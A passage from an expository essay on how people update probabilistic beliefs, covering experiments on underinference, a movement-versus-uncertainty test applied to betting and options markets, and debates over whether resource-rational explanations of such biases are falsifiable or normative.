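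Their participants came closest to Bayes' rule under a linear payment rule, which encourages exaggeration. Suppose it pays a dollar multiplied by the probability that a person gave to the true urn. Someone who is 70% sure can expect 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 cents if she says 70%, but 70 cents if she says 100%. This exaggeration partly offsets conservatism, and many of the answers were too high. Payment can therefore improve people's answers without improving their reasoning.

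Feedback giving the correct posteriors only taught Donnell and Du Charme's participants to give more extreme answers. Feedback about actual outcomes may teach something more useful. In Wheeler and Beach's betting experiment, it improved the accuracy of both people's bets and their ideas about how samples vary.

Benjamin distinguishes three ways to reduce such errors. The first is to present the problem differently, for example by using natural frequencies. The second is to train people to think about it correctly. Benjamin mentions work by Morewedge and colleagues which suggests that instructional games may have more lasting and more general effects than traditional lessons. The third is to do the calculation for people, as in Edwards's system for the Air Force.

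Practice also helped in the card experiments, but it did not reliably remove the bias, at least within one session. Augenblick and colleagues measured how much *c* changes when the strength of a card rises by one unit of log odds, roughly the difference between a useless card and one with a diagnosticity of 73%. For a Bayesian the change is zero. Their estimates imply that in the first experiment *c* fell by 0.53 per unit in the first of the 12 rounds but by only 0.07 in the last. In the second experiment, which had 15 rounds, it fell by about 1.2 per unit at the start and 0.7 at the end.

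### Reflective people

In the first card experiment, participants also took a three-question cognitive reflection test. *c* fell by about 0.18 per unit of strength among people who answered all three questions correctly, and by about 0.48 among those who got all three wrong. People who followed the news less also showed more of the bias.

Scores on this test depend partly on effort, since they were the one thing that the large bonus in Nairobi clearly improved. People who check their answer about the bat and ball may therefore be closer to Bayes' rule because they also take more care over the cards, rather than because they are cleverer. The researchers in Nairobi found no robust sign that the large bonus helped students with better grades or higher intelligence-test scores more than it helped the others.

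### Basketball fans

People might do better with familiar evidence than with decks of 337 cards. Augenblick and colleagues therefore asked 500 American basketball fans to judge a team's chance of winning an imaginary professional game. Each fan saw four situations, one from each quarter, starting with two minutes and 40 seconds left in the quarter. The fans learned which team was ahead, by one point or by five, and how likely it was to win. They then saw four possessions in a row, each ending in a basket or a miss, and gave a new probability after each.

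A basket late in the game is much stronger evidence about the winner than the same basket in the first quarter, because the other team has less time to respond. The researchers measured the strength of this evidence with a public calculator based on the results of past games.

Nearly all the fans updated their beliefs in the right direction, and they treated later baskets as stronger evidence than earlier ones, but not by enough. They gave events in the first quarter about 1.6 times their proper weight and events in the fourth less than two-thirds of it, changing from overweighting to underweighting around the third quarter.

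In the formula for perceived strength, *k* × *S*^β, the fans' β was 0.41, well below the 0.76 in the first card experiment, so they responded even less to differences in strength. Their *k* was 0.40, which puts the crossover from overinference to underinference at a strength of about 0.21, equivalent to a card with a diagnosticity of 55%. The crossovers in the card experiments were at 64% and 68%. People may therefore expect weaker evidence from one basket than from one card, which fits the idea that they shrink perceived strength towards a level typical of the situation.

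The fans showed the bias even though they knew the game. Their knowledge may still have reduced it, but the researchers did not test people who know nothing about basketball for comparison. The lower β could also be due to the harder task, since the fans had no percentages to work from.

### A test that needs no right answer

Outside such experiments, nobody knows exactly how far a piece of news should move a belief. Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a test for Bayesian updating that doesn't require knowing this and uses two quantities.

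- The *movement* of a belief is the sum of its squared changes.
- The *uncertainty* of a belief *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

A Bayesian's expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. To see why, suppose a belief goes from *p* to *q*. A little algebra gives

movement − fall in uncertainty = (*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

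A Bayesian who expected her belief to rise or fall on average would already have changed it. The average of *q* is therefore *p*, and the right-hand side averages zero.

If beliefs above 50% tend to come back down and beliefs below 50% tend to come back up, the right-hand side of the formula is positive and there is too much movement. If beliefs tend to keep going in the same direction, there is too little movement.

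Suppose somebody draws one chip from an urn that is equally likely to be 70% red or 70% blue, and then opens the urn to see which it is. Her uncertainty falls from 0.25 to zero, whatever estimate she gives before opening it. The table compares three people who see a red chip.

| Answer after the chip | Movement at the chip | Expected movement when the urn is opened | Total | Fall in uncertainty |
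|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 70% (Bayes' rule) | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

A person who underinfers changes their beliefs too little overall, and one who overinfers changes them too much. With enough such cases, an observer could detect both errors from the beliefs without knowing what was in the urns.

### Betting markets and share options

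Augenblick and colleagues applied the test to prices on Betfair, an exchange where people bet against one another. A bet at odds of 3 to 1 implies a probability of 25%, and the odds change during the game. Their data cover more than five million transactions from about 260,000 sporting events between 2006 and 2014.

They also used options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A trader can combine several options into a bet that pays a dollar only if the index ends within a certain range on a certain date. The price of that bet implies a probability for the range. The researchers followed ten such ranges over the last 100 trading days before each of 955 expiry dates between 1996 and 2018.

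The researchers could not measure the strength of each piece of news, so they used the time remaining as a proxy. Today's news usually reveals little about where the index will be in three months, but a lot about where it will be tomorrow. Similarly, a goal or basket usually reveals less about the final result early in a game than late in it. If traders overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news, prices should move too much early on and too little near the end.

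The researchers divided each game or option period into 24 equal windows. For each kind of market, they fitted a straight line relating the average movement in each window to the average fall in uncertainty. For a Bayesian, the line starts at zero and has a slope of 1.

| Market | Start of the line | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 0.0009 | 0.918 |
| Basketball | 0.0018 | 0.806 |
| Baseball | 0.0026 | 0.889 |
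| Ice hockey | 0.0018 | 0.945 |
| American football | 0.0015 | 0.912 |
| S&P 500 options | 0.0065 | 0.680 |

All six lines start above zero and have slopes below 1, and chance is unlikely to explain either result in any market. A starting value of 0.0018 corresponds to a probability that rises by three percentage points and then falls by three when nobody has learned anything about the outcome. In basketball, movement switched from too much to too little around the end of the third quarter, at about the same point as for the fans. In the options market, the switch came about ten days before expiry.

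### What prices reveal about beliefs

These traders risked real money, and many presumably had experience, so the results suggest that stakes and expertise do not remove the pattern. But the researchers did not vary either one, and their data are prices rather than individual traders' beliefs.

Share options pose a special difficulty because people may value a dollar more when the market has crashed. If so, they will pay more for a bet that pays off in a crash, and option prices will overstate how likely they think a crash is. Augenblick and colleagues corrected for this under many assumptions about how much people dislike risk, and the results hardly changed. In their main version, the slope for options rose from 0.680 to 0.733 and the intercept fell from 0.0065 to 0.0060.

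Trading can also make prices more volatile than anyone's beliefs, because speculators often move prices further in response to news than individuals would move their own estimates. The researchers reply that they compare early and late periods of the same market, so a constant distortion would not produce the switch. That holds only if the link between prices and beliefs stays the same as the market nears its end, and the link might change if different people trade in the last minutes of a game.

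Other biases can affect the test. Base-rate neglect pulls beliefs back towards 50% and so tends to create too much movement. If traders treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher, there will be too little movement. Neither bias alone would obviously explain a change between too much and too little movement, but the test cannot rule out a mix of the two whose balance shifts over time.

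Random fluctuations in prices could also cause movement without information. The researchers reduced them by using only the first sports bet in each minute, and they found a similar pattern in the options data after a separate correction for noise. Noise could explain only the excess movement early on, because it adds movement at every stage and so would hide a shortfall near the end.

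## Whether resource-rational explanations can fail, and whether they make a bias rational

No result could count against resource-rational explanations if theorists can always propose that a task takes more mental effort after a prediction fails. For example, a defender could reply to the Nairobi results, perhaps correctly, that the main effort is in finding a method rather than applying it, and that even a month's income is not enough to justify that effort.

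### Choosing a cost to fit the bias

Psychologists made this complaint about Bayesian models before resource-rational ones became popular. Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argued that modellers can alter priors, likelihoods and the values of outcomes in so many arbitrary ways that their models are unfalsifiable. They called the results "just so" stories, which can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Matt Jones and Bradley Love had published a critique of such models in 2011. Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, pointed to how researchers select tasks and models. If researchers mostly report tasks on which people do well, and pick whichever version of the model fits each task, people will look more rational than they are.

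In a resource-rational theory, the modeller also chooses the limit on mental resources or the penalty for using them. Suppose someone answers 83% to Edwards's problem with eight red chips and four blue ones, where the correct answer is 97%. The table lists four explanations, each with a setting chosen to produce 83%. The last column applies the same settings to a new problem, in which the mostly red urn has a prior probability of 90%, two blue chips are drawn, and the correct answer is 62%.

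| Explanation of the 83% | Setting | Answer to the new problem |
|---|---|---|
| Each mental sample takes effort | Five samples, β = 1 | 59% |
| Each step of adjustment from the prior takes effort | Three steps, each removing a third of the gap | 71% |
| Changing a belief carries a penalty | λ = 1.14 | 80% |
| She doubts some of the draws | Trusts 49% of them | 80% |

We could defend any of the first three as the best use of something scarce. Three steps of adjustment are best, for example, if a step is as bad as six points of error, because the third step removes about seven points and a fourth would remove fewer than five. The distrustful person has no limitation. Fitting the 83% doesn't show which explanation is right, but most of them give different answers to the new problem. The penalty and the distrust still give the same answer, and will for any sample of chips from these urns, so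 we have to change the urns to tell them apart. After one chip from a 90% urn, with equal priors, the penalty implies an answer of 74% and the distrust 70%.

The same thing happens with real theories. In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article on resource-rational analysis, Adam Sanborn and colleagues describe three rival accounts of errors such as the conjunction fallacy, each said to save resources in its own way. People might average the probabilities of "bank teller" and "feminist" instead of multiplying them, which is more robust when their probability estimates are noisy. They might represent events in the way quantum models do, which is more compact. Or they might draw few mental samples, which saves time. Sanborn and colleagues think sampling has the best independent support, but they accept that resource rationality cannot decide between the three accounts, and that only experiments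 for which the accounts predict different results can do so.

### Measuring the limits first

Lieder and Griffiths call revising the cognitive limits a model assumes after a failed prediction "a double-edged sword". It can reveal a limit that nobody had noticed, but it can also make a plain mistake look efficient. They propose measuring the limits separately, for instance by testing how fast a person can carry out a simple mental operation or how much she can hold in memory. Without such measurements, they want researchers to judge a model by how well it predicts findings it was not built to explain.

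One prediction that passed such a test is a rule for choosing between bets, which a computer derived before anyone had seen people use it. The simple model's prediction about when people stop looking at evidence failed. In the standard experiment, people watch moving dots and decide whether more of them are going left or right. They earn points for correct answers and go at their own pace, so waiting longer makes each answer more accurate but leaves time for fewer answers. In 2006, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues worked out how much evidence a person should collect to earn the most points per second. People collect more than that, although the usual complaint is that they think too little. The model might still be right if people hate being wrong more than the points imply, but that assumption would need its own test.

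Other results are harder to judge. In one study of planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent, but followed the best strategy only about 55% of the time. Whether 86% is impressive depends on how well a quite different strategy would have done.

Resource-rational explanations can also be tested in children, whose limits change with age and can be estimated fairly directly. Children younger than about eight to twelve often fail to combine what they see with what they have learned to expect, which adults do nearly as well as an ideal Bayesian. In their commentary, Vikranth Bejjanki and Richard Aslin report that six- and seven-year-olds matched adults on a simpler version of the task. The children apparently already had the ability, but the complexity of the original task kept them from using it. This is more direct evidence for a resource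 limit than a good fit to adult errors would be.

Several commentators doubted that measurement would be so easy. Cvetomir Dimov points out that every experiment reflects many mental processes, so the capacity of any one is hard to isolate. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford note that some models set a fixed limit on a resource while others let people use more of it with a growing penalty, and that these assumptions lead to different predictions when circumstances change. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs would allow only one kind of limit, on how much information the mind can carry from one stage to the next. Lieder and Griffiths answer that a shortage of time is different from a shortage of memory. I think they are right about that, but a theory that allows many kinds of limit needs many measurements, and hardly anyone studying belief updating has made them.

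### A method or a claim about people

Lieder and Griffiths also say that resource rationality is mainly a method for generating hypotheses. As a method, it could be useless but not false. In his commentary, Dobromir Rahnev accepts the method but objects that their article repeatedly goes further and makes a claim about how people behave, as when it describes people's ways of deciding as "surprisingly resource-rational". A person who has to run 1,000 metres will adapt to her limits by jogging rather than sprinting, but she is unlikely to jog at exactly the best pace. Measuring how fast her muscles tire will help us understand her running whether or not her pace is the best one.

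Rahnev and Rachel Denison had argued in 2018 that researchers should stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and instead describe the whole decision process, including people's priors, the costs they weigh and the rule by which they decide. They reviewed experiments on simple perceptual decisions and found that people usually fall short of the best possible performance. Rahnev adds that if people fall short in the simplest tasks anyone has devised, there is little reason to expect better in daily life.

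In their reply, Lieder and Griffiths agree that the method could not prove people resource-rational even if they were. They say its successes show that the assumption of resource rationality is useful. This is a fair answer to the charge of unfalsifiability, but an assumption's usefulness cannot show that people are rational. Yet the original article proposes to redefine "cognitive bias" as a departure from resource rationality instead of from logic or probability theory, so many errors would no longer count as biases.

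The earlier dispute had followed the same pattern. In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied that the critics had misunderstood why people build Bayesian models and had not compared the approach with specific alternatives. Bowers and Davis (2012) answered that modellers, whatever their stated aims, in practice treat a successful model as evidence that people are close to optimal.

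Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus point out in their commentary that people drive drunk, die taking selfies and forget to pull the ripcord of a parachute. It is hard to believe that the thought these people saved was worth it. Lieder and Griffiths reply that a procedure can be the best available on average and still fail badly in a particular case. That is correct, but it means only systematic errors can count against the theory.

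Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues supplied some. In a 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson, people who believed that Jesus was the son of God read a fake news report that newly discovered letters proved he was not. Those who accepted the report as true then believed more strongly in his divinity. A shortage of time or memory could make a person change her belief too little, but it is not obvious why it would make her change it in the wrong direction. In their reply, Lieder and Griffiths point to published Bayesian models of this effect. Mandelbaum and colleagues had already objected that such models assume people distrust the source, which these readers did not, and Lieder and Griffiths do not answer that objection.

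Their other example is an illusion of weight. People lift a box weighing 250 grams, then lift it together with two boxes of 30 grams each, and report that the single box felt heavier than all three. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people estimate volume and density, pull each estimate towards a typical value, and multiply the two. A hypothetical calculation shows that this can produce the illusion. Suppose a person judges density correctly but moves her estimate of volume halfway to a typical volume of two boxes. She then estimates the single box at 1.5 × 250 = 375 grams and the three together at 2.5 × 103 = 258 grams. Lieder and Griffiths devised this explanation after learning of the illusion, so by their own rule it needs to predict something new.

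### Finding the best procedure can be harder than the original problem

Iris van Rooij and her colleagues object on mathematical grounds. Many Bayesian calculations are what computer scientists call *intractable*, meaning that any method guaranteed to solve them takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A common defence is that people only behave as if they did the calculation, just as a bird flies without knowing aerodynamics.

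van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, reply that the difficulty lies in the problem itself, so an unconscious method cannot escape it any more than a conscious one. Nor could evolution have stored all the answers in advance, because people constantly understand sentences and sort objects that nobody has met before. Saying that people use a shortcut does not help either. A quick shortcut must disagree with the intractable theory in infinitely many cases, and in those cases the two predict different behaviour, so they cannot both describe what people do. In an earlier paper, van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, recommended changing the theory itself to one that people could carry out.

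Resource rationality looks like a theory of that kind, since it accounts for the resources that computation uses. But somebody or something has to find the best procedure, and there may be very many candidates. If situations differ in just ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 possible situations and about 10^308 rules for giving one of two answers to each. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never have to search through these rules, because evolution and learning have usually done so already.

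Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, examined whether evolution could find a mind whose actions are good enough on average across a set of situations, without using more than a set amount of resources. They showed how to translate a known hard puzzle into this task. In the puzzle, you must choose triples from a list so that every item appears exactly once. A quick and reliable way to find good-enough minds would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, and computer scientists are almost sure that no such way exists. Random mutation makes no difference, because random search has the same limits.

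The proof covers the best procedure, a procedure that is only good enough, and a mind that relies on a set of simple heuristics. Strangely, a mind that maximizes expected utility by checking every possibility would be easy to evolve, because its program is short, but it would take far too long to run.

The theorem rules out a search that succeeds in every possible environment, but evolution had to succeed only in ours. Rich and colleagues suspect that our world is "friendly", meaning that the problems we face tend to be ones that minds can solve. So the proof does not show that people use their resources badly, but it does mean that the claim that evolution found resource-rational strategies needs its own evidence. Lieder and Griffiths offer some evidence that people learn such strategies, since people seem to get closer to them as they gain experience of a new environment. This evidence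 is less useful for urn tasks, because few people have had enough experience with urns to learn from it.

Lieder and Griffiths also concede that evolution and learning shape a procedure only where its performance matters. If many procedures do almost equally well, people may end up with any of them. This makes the theory more plausible but weaker. For the person who draws mental samples, suppose each one is worth drawing if it lowers her expected squared error by at least 0.0035. Five samples then minimize the total of error and effort, but any number from three to eight keeps that total within 10% of the minimum. Three samples imply an average answer of 78% to Edwards's problem, and eight imply 87%. If evolution and learning only bring people within 10% of the minimum, the theory allows every answer in that range.

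### People who solve a different problem

All these theories assume that we know what problem a person is trying to solve. Aba Szollosi and Ben Newell reject this assumption in their commentary. They argue that people decide for themselves how to represent a situation and can change their minds, much as scientists do, whereas a programmer decides what a cash register is for and how it represents the goods. Szollosi and Newell later argued, with Chris Donkin, for explanations of learning and decision-making that don't use probabilities.

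Some people in Edwards's experiments, such as those who always moved the same number of washers, may fit this description. They may have had their own idea of what the washers were for, and no probability in mind to report, accurately or not. In that case it would be a mistake to ask how many samples they drew or how much they disliked changing their beliefs.

Szollosi and Newell recommend changing one feature of a task at a time and then questioning people closely about what they think that feature does. This is good advice for urn experiments, where researchers have mostly recorded people's numerical answers and not their reasons. But a theorist who can assume any representation of the problem has at least as much flexibility as one who can choose a cost, and almost any answer is sensible under some interpretation of the question. A theory without probabilities also has to explain why *c*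 falls so regularly as the evidence gets stronger. Lieder and Griffiths regard the ability to represent a problem in different ways as one more resource that people can use well or badly.

### A good procedure can produce a bad belief

Even if a resource-rational explanation passed every test, it would leave open whether the bias is rational. Van Rooij and colleagues, crediting David Danks, distinguish between showing that a behaviour is optimal and showing that people behave that way because it is optimal. Somebody might answer 83% because she dislikes large numbers, and this might happen to save her exactly the right amount of effort. We could then excuse her answer as efficient, but efficiency would not be why she gave it. Or she might have inherited a habit that served her ancestors well but serves her badly. The habit's past efficiency would explain her answer, but would give her no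 reason to stand by it.

There is also a difference between a rational procedure and a rational belief. Consider again the person who draws five mental samples for each question and corrects the count with β at 1. If this is the best use of her time, her procedure is rational. But look at what she believes after seeing the eight red chips and four blue ones. On average, she gives these probabilities:

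- the urn is mostly red: 83.38%
- the urn is mostly red and the next chip will be red: 62.65%
- the urn is mostly red and the next chip will be blue: 35.01%

The last two probabilities should add up to the first, 83.38%, but they add up to 97.67%. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if its claim is true. A bookmaker could sell her tickets on the two more specific claims for a total of $97.67 and buy one from her on the general claim for $83.38. The payoffs cancel whatever happens, so she loses $14.29. Her beliefs are therefore incoherent, even though her policy for forming them may be the best she has.

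In his commentary, Matteo Colombo asks what would make resource rationality a norm. The usual defences of Bayesian norms rely on Dutch book arguments and on accuracy, and it is not obvious that they apply to resource rationality. Lieder and Griffiths reply that resource rationality gets its authority from expected utility theory, because a resource-rational mind achieves the most it can over the long run. This seems to me a good answer about procedures, such as when to stop thinking. But it doesn't establish how strongly eight red chips and four blue ones support a mostly red urn, because that doesn't depend on how busy the person judging it is.

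### What to say about 83%

Some philosophers think that the norm itself should take account of a person's limits. Thomas Icard argued in 2018 that we need a notion of rationality suited to agents with limited computing power, and should then ask when such agents would do well to reason in a roughly Bayesian way. David Thorstad, following Simon, focuses on how people inquire rather than on the beliefs they end up with. He argues that people with limited minds often have to trade coherence against accuracy, because making every belief fit with the others takes effort that could have gone into getting more of them right. On this view, the incoherent probabilities above are not a serious failing.

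In her 2019 book *Unsettled Thoughts*, Julia Staffel argues that rationality comes in degrees, with Bayesian coherence as the ideal. On her view, people who can't reach the ideal should still try to get closer, because they gain more of its benefits as they approach it in the right way, becoming more accurate or less open to sure losses.

Suppose our participant has a minute for Edwards's problem, no pencil, and twenty more questions to answer. She draws her five samples and says 83%. She is rational by a bounded standard such as Icard's, provided no better procedure was available, but her belief falls slightly short by Staffel's standard. Her expected squared-error penalty, calculated from the correct probability, is 0.250 if she stays at 50%, 0.050 if she says 83% and 0.032 if she says 97%. Her answer therefore achieves 91% of the reduction in expected penalty that the evidence makes possible.

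Now somebody shows her the calculation. She learns nothing new about the urn, yet she ought to change her answer to 97%. If her evidence had supported exactly 83%, she would have no reason to change it. I think this favours keeping Bayes' rule as the standard for the belief. A defender of the bounded norm can reply that 83% was right before and 97% is right for her now, because the help made a better answer easier to reach. But that describes what it was sensible for her to do with her minute. Most people in her position would say that they had been wrong about the urn, without meaning that they had wasted their time.

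The bounded view has the advantage of distinguishing between people who give the same answer for different reasons. A second participant might have paper, an hour to spare and 130 dollars at stake, and still say 83% after a moment's thought. Her belief is exactly as far from 97% as the first participant's, so we can't tell them apart by their beliefs alone, although she has plainly been careless and the first participant has not.

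A third participant works out the answer, gets 97%, and reports 83% as her considered belief because she dislikes changing her mind so much. Theories that penalise changing a belief describe people this way. A shortage of time or computing power cannot excuse her, since she has already worked out the answer. To call her rational, we would have to count her reluctance itself as a disadvantage of changing her mind. People may really feel such a disadvantage, and it may sometimes be worth avoiding, as with a politician who would lose her party. But if any reluctance to believe something counts as a reason not to believe it, then no answer to Edwards's problem is irrational, and the philosophical defence is as flexible as the models that Bowers and Davis criticised.
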